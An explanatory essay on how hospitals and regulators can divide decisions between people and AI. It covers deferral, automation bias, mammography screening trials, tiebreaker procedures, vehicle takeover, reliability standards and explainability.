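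Developers could train a separate model to predict when the machine will fail. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested this on forecasts of when the Columbia River would become dangerously warm. The separate model was slightly better than the machine's own confidence at ranking forecasts by how likely they were to be wrong, with an AUC of 0.889 against 0.869. Yet applying Chow's rule to the machine's own confidence led to lower costs, 0.416 a day against 0.567. A good ranking doesn't help much if the cutoff is in the wrong place. The separate model beat the machine's own confidence in only six of twelve forecasting models, so it is worth getting that confidence right first.

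### What happens when a person receives a deferred case

Researchers usually test deferral by simulation. They collect answers from doctors working alone and from the machine, then calculate what would have happened if the machine had handed some cases to the doctors. This assumes that a doctor who receives a deferred case will decide as she would have if the machine did not exist.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who read written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and decided how to treat them. The condition has three common causes, which can occur together and need different treatments. The AI predicted each cause separately, so it could give some predictions and withhold others. When it withheld one, the screen showed the message "the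 model defers to you". Clinicians had to confirm beforehand that they understood this to mean the AI was giving no opinion either way.

Clinicians working alone chose correctly 62% of the time in cases where the researchers had identified the prediction as potentially harmful. Nearly all of these predictions were wrong. Clinicians who saw them were right 50% of the time, and those who saw the deferral message were right 55% of the time. The difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, but clinicians who saw the message failed to give 42% of the needed treatments, compared with 31% when they worked alone. They gave unnecessary treatments about as often in both cases.

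They may have taken the lack of an AI prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or the causes the AI did list may have come to mind more easily. After a deferral, the rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher among clinicians who had used decision-support software before and 13 points higher among the others. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and older people. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could also explain part of the increase in missed treatments.

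Accuracy in this experiment was somewhat higher when the AI withheld its wrong predictions than when it showed them, so *OmniMed-Jev* seems to go too far in concluding that deferral moves errors around without removing them. But simulations of deferral are probably too optimistic. In the running example, if the message raised the doctor's error rate on hard requests from 10% to 17%, the total would be 420 errors, and the hospital would do better to let the machine decide everything.

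### Giving the difficult cases more attention

If the machine takes over the easy cases, the people who used to handle them have more time for the rest. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) treat this as an allocation problem, in which a hospital has a fixed number of doctor readings and can assign several to one case and none to another. They tested the idea on eye photographs that doctors use to check for damage from diabetes. Doctors made errors in about 5.5% of cases and the algorithm in about 4%. The best division of work between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%.

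The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the photographs, so even a hospital that considered a machine's mistake much worse than a doctor's could sensibly leave those to the algorithm. Several doctors could then read each of the remaining photographs. In the running example, three doctors could vote on each of the 2,000 hard requests. If each doctor was wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on 2.8% of these requests, or 56. Adding the machine's 80 confident errors brings the total to 136. This would take 6,000 readings, compared with 10,000 for a full review. Real doctors would do less well because they tend to find the same requests hard.

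Breast cancer screening provides the best evidence that a machine can direct human effort safely. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to screening in which an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images. As *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes, software scored each examination from 1 to 10, with the scale set so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also flagged the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

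A radiologist still read every image, so the machine never cleared a woman by itself. The trial tested whether a second radiologist was necessary for about nine women in ten when the first had help from AI. It did not test whether AI can decide alone. For examinations with risk scores of 8 or more, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to read the images without the marks first. However, they could see the risk score from the beginning, and a low score might have made them less careful.

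The AI-supported group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the standard group's 109,692. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI-supported group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the standard group (5.0 per 1,000). The false-positive rate was about the same in both groups.

Finding more cancers at screening does not show that the method is safe, since the single reader might still have missed dangerous ones. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result, before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the standard group.

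| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the first row as a 12% reduction in cancers diagnosed after screening. But there were only 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The result does rule out the increase of 20% or more that the researchers had decided in advance would be unacceptable. It doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

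The AI-supported group also had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 65 might otherwise have been found at the next screening round, and finding them earlier would still be a benefit. Others might never have caused harm, and detecting those is called overdiagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The results also come from one country, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Even so, they are much stronger evidence than a simulation. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce the method.

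A Spanish trial went further and let the AI clear women by itself. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) included 31,301 women and had each woman's mammogram read in two ways. One was standard double reading. In the other, the AI's low-risk classifications were final, and two radiologists with AI support read the remaining examinations. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the second method required radiologists to read only about a third of the examinations. It found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women. Standard double reading still protected every woman in the trial. In a programme that used only the second method, no radiologist would see about two-thirds of the mammograms, and cancers that the AI had wrongly classified as low-risk would appear only later, as interval cancers.

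### Separate judgments and a tiebreaker

Deferral and triage both rely on the machine to identify difficult cases. A hospital can avoid that by having a person and the machine decide every case without seeing each other's answers, and treating disagreement as the sign of difficulty. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this the hybrid confirmation tree. If the person and the AI agree, their decision stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer breaks the tie.

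The first person only has to answer the question as well as she can, not judge whether the machine is right. This fits the evidence that human checkers are often bad at telling good advice from bad. The final decision is also always one that at least one person chose independently.

If p is each person's accuracy and q is the machine's, and all errors are independent, the accuracy of the procedure is

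pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

The terms stand for the cases where the first person and the machine are both right, where only the first person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with her, and where only the machine is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it. With p at 88% and q at 96%, accuracy is 97.7%. In 10,000 requests, the first doctor and the machine would agree on a wrong answer in 48 and disagree in 1,504, of which the second doctor would decide about 180 wrongly. The total is 228 errors, far fewer than the 400 the machine would make alone.

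The procedure's accuracy depends heavily on errors being independent. If each doctor were wrong in 60% of the requests the machine gets wrong and in 10% of the others, her overall error rate would still be 12%, but the procedure would make 432 errors. It also takes 11,504 readings, compared with 2,000 for deferral, because a doctor has to decide every request before anyone knows whether the machine agrees.

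Berger and colleagues compared the procedure with ordinary AI advice using ten existing datasets. These contained 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The researchers simulated the procedure by pairing people who had judged the same case without help and calculating what each pair and the AI would have decided, so no one actually worked under it.

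The tiebreaker procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the AI was right and people disagreed with it, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people with AI advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, while the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Across all cases where the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than advice. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

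The procedure improves accuracy by making better use of a good machine, but people using it catch fewer of the machine's mistakes than people given ordinary AI advice. This is awkward for anyone who wants a human backstop mainly to catch those mistakes. The procedure also doesn't always beat the machine alone. Where people with AI advice had done worse than the AI, the procedure narrowed the gap.

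The tiebreaker procedure also needs competent people. On fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so a tiebreaker was little better than chance. When the AI explained its answers on that task, the procedure did worse than AI advice in three of seven comparisons. Skill matters most in the person who breaks the tie. People with low accuracy did 17 points better when paired with a highly accurate tiebreaker than they would have done with AI advice. Since tiebreakers were needed in only 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, a hospital could reserve its most experienced doctors for that job.

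### Taking over in an emergency

The problem is harder in road vehicles because the traffic keeps moving while the person takes over. In a conditionally automated car, Level 3 on the industry's scale, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, such as on a motorway in good weather. The driver may look away from the road but must be ready to take over when the car signals that it can't handle a situation. She then has to understand the traffic around her before she can do anything useful.

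Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a car whose driver doesn't respond to the signal to take over normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds.

Ten seconds is enough for many drivers to take back control from an automated car, but not for all. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and generally longer if they had been reading. Steady steering can take even longer to recover. In an earlier simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, it took drivers 35 to 40 seconds. Average takeover time is therefore a poor measure of safety, because the system has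 to work for the slowest drivers too.

Under the deferral rule, a car should hand over control only if the driver's expected loss at that moment is lower than its own. An excellent driver who has been watching a film for twenty minutes may still be the worse choice for the next ten seconds. Deferral works better when the system can foresee the problem, such as the end of the motorway, and give the driver a minute's notice.

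The alternative is a vehicle that can bring itself to a safe stop without help. Driverless taxis must be able to do this because nobody sits in the driver's seat, and in 2026 they carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. Conditionally automated cars have made less progress. Mercedes-Benz, one of the first companies to sell them, left the feature out of the updated S-Class it introduced in early 2026. It concentrated on assistance systems that the driver has to supervise all the time, which brings back the problem of watching a machine that rarely fails.

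Stopping isn't always safe. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, as its software required after a collision, and dragged her about six metres. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across the same city. Waymo's taxis could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go on. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting taxis added to the traffic jams. A backstop that can handle occasional requests from each vehicle may fail when a single event affects all of them.

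Prescription renewals rarely need an answer within seconds, but the hospital still has to decide what happens while a request waits for a doctor. Refusing the renewal in the meantime can be dangerous because it can leave a gap in treatment. For many drugs, a few days' supply would probably be safer than either a full renewal or a refusal.

### The machine as checker

The roles can also be reversed, with the person deciding and the machine looking for mistakes. The machine can check every case without getting tired. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both this arrangement and its opposite. Seventy doctors diagnosed written cases and proposed next steps. One group saw the analysis of an AI based on GPT-4 first. The other group first answered using ordinary medical resources, then entered their answers into the AI, which produced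 its own analysis and a critique comparing the two. The doctors could then change their answers.

Doctors who used the AI as a second opinion raised their average score from 75% on their first answers to 82%, though some of the improvement might reflect the chance to think again. On the final diagnosis and next steps, their scores improved in 36% of cases and got worse in 8%. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%, which was not significantly different from the second-opinion group's score. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than either group's score.

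The trial also showed that a machine can be influenced by the person it is checking. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list of diagnoses contained all three of the doctor's in 3% of cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when it saw the doctor's answers first, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. A checker that repeats the doctor's diagnosis may make her more confident in a mistake. The simplest remedy is to have the machine finish its analysis before it receives hers.

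Even an independent checker helps only if the doctor acts on correct objections. In the running example, if their errors were independent, the machine would disagree with her in 1,504 requests and be right in 1,152 of them. If she responded as people with AI advice did in Berger and colleagues' data, she would accept 34% of the correct objections and 20% of the wrong ones. Her errors would fall from 1,200 to about 879, still more than twice as many as the machine would make alone. Using the machine as a checker therefore makes most sense when a person has to make the decision anyway.

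When a machine disagrees with a decision, the case can also go to further review instead of back to the person who made it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which an AI read mammograms alongside two radiologists, who did not know its results. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to a joint discussion even when both radiologists had cleared it. The AI could add a case to the discussion but could not remove one, so its misses left women no worse off than under ordinary double reading. However, it did not reduce the two radiologists' initial reading work.

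## How reliable must an AI be before it may decide?

However a hospital divides the work, it must decide how reliable the machine has to be before any of its decisions take effect. A machine with an error rate of 4%, against a doctor's 12%, would meet some proposed standards and fail others.

### Significantly better than people

Zerilli and colleagues argue that, with few exceptions, an algorithm should not make a high-stakes decision unless it is significantly better at it than people are. Their main reason is that a machine can be reliable enough to make people stop checking it but still fail often enough to do harm. This problem doesn't arise with plainly unreliable machines, which people watch closely, or with machines that hardly ever fail, which don't need watching.

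An organisation then has three options, which it can combine:

1. use a tool so plainly imperfect that people keep checking it,
2. automate only the parts of the task that a machine does almost perfectly, and leave the rest to a person, or
3. wait until the machine is nearly perfect.

A weak tool can still be useful if it draws on information that people lack. In an example from Zerilli and colleagues, a reoffending score uses far more past cases than a judge could remember, although the judge still has to answer the whole question herself. But people don't always notice that a tool is weak. In the mammogram and heart-sound experiments, the AI was often wrong but still misled many participants. A tool may have to fail often and obviously to keep people alert. Zerilli and colleagues also think it is promising for employers to plant errors in a good tool's output, because this makes the tool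 seem less reliable than it is.

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about two million injury claims a year and accepts about 96% of them, is an example of partial automation. In 2018 it planned to introduce software that would check whether a claim was complete, identify the type of accident and use 12 million earlier claims to estimate whether the claim should succeed. The software could accept a claim but not decline one, and any other claim would go to a member of staff. A mistake by the software might cost the scheme money, but it could not deprive an injured person of cover. This design suits decisions in which one of the two possible errors is mild. A hospital can't easily copy it for prescription renewals, because wrongly approving a renewal is the more dangerous error and wrongly refusing one can also cause harm.

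Zerilli and colleagues treat "nearly perfect" and "better than human" as roughly the same standard, but a system can be much better than a human without being nearly perfect. The machine in the running example makes a third as many errors as the doctor but is still wrong 400 times in 10,000.

Complacency alone doesn't justify waiting for a better machine than that one. If the doctor stops checking altogether, all 400 of the machine's errors take effect, but she would have made 1,200 by herself. Complacency is a stronger objection to a machine that an organisation accepts only because it expects people to catch the errors. Suppose a machine makes 1,500 errors and a hospital expects its doctors to correct half of them, leaving 750. If they correct only a tenth, 1,350 remain, and the hospital would have done better without the machine.

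Complacency can also spoil an upgrade. In an earlier example, 160 of the old machine's 400 errors got past the doctor, and halving its errors made things worse because she then caught fewer of them. A new machine that makes fewer than 160 errors avoids this danger, even if she catches none of them. In general, an upgrade is safe from complacency if

new machine's error rate < old machine's error rate × (1 − old catch rate)

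This threshold is 1.6% in the example, which is well short of perfection.

However, the formula counts every error equally. Zerilli and colleagues think the danger of complacency practically disappears when a machine is very reliable, and they cite automatic gearboxes and headlights. Drivers usually notice when these fail, and most failures aren't deadly, but a machine that renews prescriptions can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the new machine makes 100 errors, five of them fatal, while the old machine and its alert doctors let through 160, one of them fatal. The upgrade passes the test for total errors even though it adds four fatal ones. Near-perfect reliability therefore makes complacency unimportant only if the machine also passes the test for its worst errors.

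### No worse than now

If an AI brings other benefits, such as shorter waits, a hospital might require only that patients be no less safe than they are now. No trial can prove that two error rates are exactly equal, so researchers choose a margin in advance and call the new method non-inferior if the trial shows that it isn't worse by more than that margin.

Suppose doctors let through 100 unsafe renewals in every 100,000 requests, and the hospital will accept a machine if a trial shows that it lets through fewer than 120. The table gives three possible results.

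| Machine | Best estimate | 95% confidence interval | Non-inferior? | Better than the doctors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 to 115 | yes | not shown |
| B | 90 | 60 to 135 | no | not shown |
| C | 110 | 103 to 118 | yes | no, it is worse |

Machine B has the same best estimate as A but fails because the trial was too imprecise to rule out a rate above 120. Machine C passes even though the trial shows it is worse than the doctors. The MASAI trial of mammography screening gave a result like A's, ruling out a 20% increase in interval cancers without showing a reduction.

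The choice of margin can matter more than the result. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used a margin of five percentage points to compare Google's mammography AI with human readers. Two people had read each of 115,973 women's images, and the study compared the AI with the first. Including cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later, the AI identified 54.1% of cancers and the first readers 43.7%. The AI correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, and the first readers 95.2%.

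The AI was therefore non-inferior at clearing healthy women. But out of 100,000 women without cancer, it would recall 5,700 for further tests, about 19% more than the reader's 4,800. The margin would have allowed nearly 9,800 recalls. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used the same margin in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* and acknowledge that a smaller one would have been possible for healthy women because there are so many of them.

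Small losses in safety can also add up. If a hospital compares each new version with the previous one and accepts up to 20% more unsafe renewals each time, four updates could raise the number from 100 to about 207. The hospital can prevent this by comparing every version with the original doctors. But if those doctors were careless, a machine that is no worse than them will still harm many patients.

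### As safe as a careful and competent driver

British law measures self-driving cars against how people ought to drive. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, explains that this standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes drunk or distracted drivers and capable drivers who are not always careful.

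The Law Commissions, which advised on the legislation, had considered two alternative standards. One required a car to be safer than the average driver, and the other required it to be as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through her own fault. Everyone who responded to their consultation wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

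The department proposes to judge self-driving cars mainly by how they drive, such as whether they anticipate hazards, obey traffic rules and adapt to the weather. It decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Too few self-driving cars are on British roads to show whether they meet such a target, and collision figures for a car become available only after the government has had to decide whether to allow it. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, in which a car would have to drive as well as someone good enough to begin training as a driving examiner.

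Judging behaviour is less reliable when the driver isn't human. An examiner can infer a lot from a short test because a person who notices cyclists and handles roundabouts well will probably also cope with a fallen tree. But software might drive faultlessly for an hour and then misread something any learner would recognise. The department itself expects self-driving cars to bring some new kinds of risk.

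For prescriptions, the equivalent would be a doctor who reads the record properly and isn't in a hurry. Suppose she would err in 6% of cases, while the hospital's actual doctors err in 12%. A machine that errs in 8% would fail this standard, although using it instead of the doctors would prevent 400 errors in every 10,000 requests. Some people who responded to the department similarly objected to setting a higher standard for cars, because they thought it would delay the safety benefits.

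### Absolute limits

Safety engineers often limit how often a system may fail without reference to any human. Aviation authorities require that a failure capable of destroying a large airliner happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and that no single fault be able to cause it. Less serious failures have looser limits.

A hospital could set limits in the same way, with one for needless delays and a far stricter one for fatal renewals. The limits would then reflect how harmful each error is, and they wouldn't loosen if the hospital's doctors became less careful.

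But an absolute limit can block an improvement. Suppose the limit is one fatal error per million renewals, doctors make ten, and the machine makes three. Forbidding the machine would then lead to seven more deaths per million renewals. Engineers can also list the ways a valve or sensor may fail, but a system that learned from past cases can fail on an input nobody thought of.

Absolute limits also depend partly on past performance. Regulators based the one-in-a-billion limit on the record of earlier aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents, or one per ten million hours, came from failures of the aircraft's systems. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours.

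### What the public demands

People often expect more of machines than any of these standards require. A 2018 study found that the public would accept self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers (Claims Journal, *Survey*, 2018). Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed 1,745 Americans to find out why in *How safe is safe enough?* (2021). Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Respondents typically believed that two-thirds of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them, and those who thought they drove more safely demanded safer self-driving cars.

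People's inflated view of their own driving only partly explains how safe they want self-driving cars to be. In another of the researchers' studies, participants wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. When they told some participants that most people overrate themselves, those participants rated their own driving lower and required less safety from human drivers, but not significantly less from self-driving cars.

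Strict reliability requirements could lead to avoidable deaths. Shariff and colleagues describe a RAND Corporation estimate that introducing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. That benefit depends on people using the cars, but in a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. In a UT Austin survey, three in four Americans wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, although drivers can need many seconds to take over safely.

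Medical staff have similar double standards. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) found that employees of a Danish radiology department would accept an error rate of 11.3% from people but only 6.8% from AI. Patients may care less about who decides. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* (Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield, 2026) asked members and subscribers of a British charity for people with an eye disease to rank ways of having their scans read. The 181 who finished cared most about the error rate and having a second reader. They cared least about whether the first reader was a person or an AI, and they valued an AI second reader almost as much as a human one.

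These respondents volunteered, and about half of those who began the survey didn't complete it. The format may also explain some of the difference, since respondents compared whole arrangements, each with a stated error rate, instead of saying how safe a machine would have to be. People may care less about who decides when they have a clear error rate.

A regulator has no reason to raise the standard for machines just because drivers overrate themselves. Some people have a better reason to ask more of a machine, since its mistakes can affect many people at once.

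### Which human?

An AI's advantage over humans can depend on which human decision it is compared with. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI recalled 7.1% of women attending screening for the first time, while the first reader wanted to recall 11.8%. But British screening also includes a second reading and discussion of any disagreements, after which the figure was 8.5%. Compared with that full process, the AI's advantage shrinks from 4.7 percentage points to 1.4.

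In two surveys, medical specialists set a higher standard for AI that supports their own decisions than for AI used in screening. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists. Of these, 52% thought that an AI supporting a dermatologist's diagnosis should be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist, while only 38% said the same of an AI that non-specialists would use for melanoma screening. An earlier and larger study, *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, found the same pattern.

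It can make sense to demand more of an AI when an expert is there to correct it, because a dermatologist gains little from advice that is worse than her own opinion, whereas a non-specialist may have nobody better to ask. For example, a machine that errs in 8% of cases shouldn't replace the best doctor if that doctor errs in 5%, but it could help a clinic where the only alternative is an overworked junior who errs in 20%.

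The most relevant comparison for a patient is therefore between the machine and the care she would otherwise receive. As a general rule, though, this would make it easier to introduce a poor machine wherever care is already poor, and a health service could lower the standard by cutting its staff. A sensible compromise is to compare the machine with the care actually available when deciding whether to use it now, and with careful and competent care when deciding whether to keep it or look for something better.

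### Why an average isn't enough

Two machines with the same error rate can affect patients very differently. Earlier examples showed how much depends on whether the errors are needless delays or dangerous renewals, but it also matters how the errors are distributed among patients. The next table compares two machines that each make 400 errors in 10,000 requests, where 1,000 of the patients belong to a minority.

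| | Errors among 9,000 other patients | Errors among 1,000 minority patients |
|---|---|---|
| Machine D | 360 (4%) | 40 (4%) |
| Machine E | 225 (2.5%) | 175 (17.5%) |

If doctors err in 12% of cases in every group, machine E makes far fewer errors than they do overall but more for the minority. RoSPA, a British safety charity, warned in its response to the government that overall comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences. The draft British principles would require self-driving cars to avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users.

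A change that benefits a group overall can still harm some individuals. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second mammogram reader with AI, a person and the AI together found 231 cancers that two people had missed, but missed 40 that the two people had found, 35 of them high-risk. Most people would accept that tradeoff, but hospitals should know that replacing the second reader can mean missing some cancers that two people would have found.

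Errors can also affect many people at once. Suppose one machine has a 4% chance of getting each request wrong, independently of the others. In a year with 10,000 requests, it will almost always make between 340 and 460 errors. A second machine makes about 303 errors in a normal year, but in one year out of 100 a faulty update makes every decision wrong. Both average about 400 errors a year, and the second would look better after a few normal years. But 10,000 errors in one year could overwhelm both the hospital that has to treat the patients and the staff who are supposed to catch the errors.

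In interviews for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women were more willing to forgive a radiologist than an AI for missing a cancer. Most of them felt that people make mistakes and machines shouldn't. Two also pointed out that an AI's mistakes could be systematic and therefore catastrophic, whereas a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited harm.

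Kelly and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they ran the AI at 12 London screening sites without letting it influence patients' care. They had set its threshold using images from 2016, and the women attending in 2023 differed enough that the threshold no longer suited them. In one of the two services that ran the sites, the AI flagged 11.3% of women for recall, while the first human reader flagged 3.8%. In the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. The researchers adjusted the threshold after about two weeks, which brought the AI's rates down to 6.7% and 10%. The episode also shows that developers can often correct a shared error everywhere with one change, which is faster than retraining a hundred doctors with the same bad habit.

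### Does a reliable machine also have to explain itself?

Some people would refuse to let even a very reliable machine decide if nobody can follow its reasoning. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should use interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow. Many developers instead build a model too complex to follow, known as a black box, and add a separate explanation of each result. Rudin objected that such an explanation can't be completely accurate. If it matched the model in every case, the explanation could replace the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which.

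Rudin also argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate. A model with three short rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, predicted rearrest about as well as the commercial score COMPAS. Her argument is more convincing for criminal records, which contain a few meaningful facts, than for mammograms, which consist of millions of pixels.

A well-known example from medicine supports her concern. Researchers found that a model for pneumonia had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. Patients with asthma in the data did die less often, because hospitals had given them intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have endangered patients with asthma. Doctors could see that the rule was absurd, but it might have gone unnoticed in a black-box model because it made predictions about past patients more accurate.

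In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London thought it more important to test a system carefully for a particular task than to understand it, because plausible theories have often misled medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Both treatments were justified by evidence that they worked.

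In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's result if it comes from a reliable process. Evidence of reliability includes validation tests, a good record in use and the knowledge of experts. But they added that reliability alone doesn't justify acting on the result, because the right treatment also depends on what the patient values.

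Robbins (2019) argued in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on whether an AI made it. Robbins also argued that people can use an explanation to judge a decision only if they know which considerations are acceptable, in which case they could write ordinary software and wouldn't need machine learning. This second argument goes too far, because the doctors who rejected the asthma rule could recognise a bad consideration even though they couldn't have written down all the good ones.

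London is probably right that evidence of good results matters more than an explanation. A trial in which the pneumonia model made real decisions would have exposed its mistake, but only by harming patients. Interpretability is therefore most valuable before such a trial, and whenever a model is used on cases unlike those in its tests. It matters less once a model has proved reliable on similar patients.

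Explanations could also help checkers catch errors, but the evidence for this is weak. The large meta-analysis of human-AI experiments found no significant benefit on average, and newer results are not much better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (95% confidence interval 0% to 33%). Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would then be right about 73% of the time. But explanations had about the same effect on whether participants followed the advice when it was right as when it was wrong, so participants had apparently not become better at telling right advice from wrong.

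*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made people rely more on its predictions without making their decisions meaningfully more accurate. Fewer participants outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive. Earlier experiments cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) suggest that this happens because people tend to believe a long, plausible explanation without examining its logic.

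Some explanations may be more helpful. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was wrong. People were also more likely to question a decision if its visual and written explanations conflicted. An explanation probably helps a checker most when she can test part of it against what she knows. A doctor can check "The database lists no other medicines" by asking the patient, so it is more useful to her than three fluent paragraphs about why a renewal is safe.

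### A standard for the pair

All these standards can apply to a machine by itself, but if a person can override it, patients are affected by the decisions the two make together. If the standard allows at most 350 errors in 10,000 requests, the machine in the running example fails with 400. The doctor from the earlier example catches half of those errors. Together they pass if she wrongly changes 1% of the machine's correct decisions (296 errors) but fail if she wrongly changes 3% (488 errors). Approval should therefore cover the whole arrangement, including who reviews the decisions and how much time they have.

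Mammography studies show how much human readers can change an AI's results. Kelly and colleagues estimated in a simulation that replacing the second reader with AI would increase cancer detection by 17.7%. Warren and colleagues tested the same AI on images from 45,602 women at two of the screening services, but had 22 real readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the cases that needed it. The table shows the results before and after arbitration.

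| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers flagged before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Interval cancers flagged after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Healthy women cleared before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Healthy women cleared after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

The arbitrators dismissed most of the AI's false alarms, but also most of the early cancers it had found. They overruled it on 2,307 women without cancer and 93 women with cancer. After arbitration, the two arrangements detected cancer at about the same rate. The AI's results alone would have overstated both the early diagnoses and the false alarms that women would have experienced.

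The AI partly caused these mistakes. In the wrongly overruled cases that the researchers could check, it had often marked the wrong part of the breast. Unlike the readers, it also couldn't compare a woman's new images with her old ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may not have understood why the AI flagged some women for recall, and recommend clearer explanations and training with feedback. Those changes might improve the decisions that readers and the AI make together without making the AI more accurate.

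How well a person and an AI must perform together depends on the person's job. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm. The person may take over when the machine reaches its limits, detect its errors, or rely on it well enough that the two together outperform either alone. If a hospital keeps a doctor only to improve accuracy, the doctor and the machine together should at least do better than the machine alone. Otherwise the hospital is paying for a doctor who doesn't improve its decisions and may make them worse.

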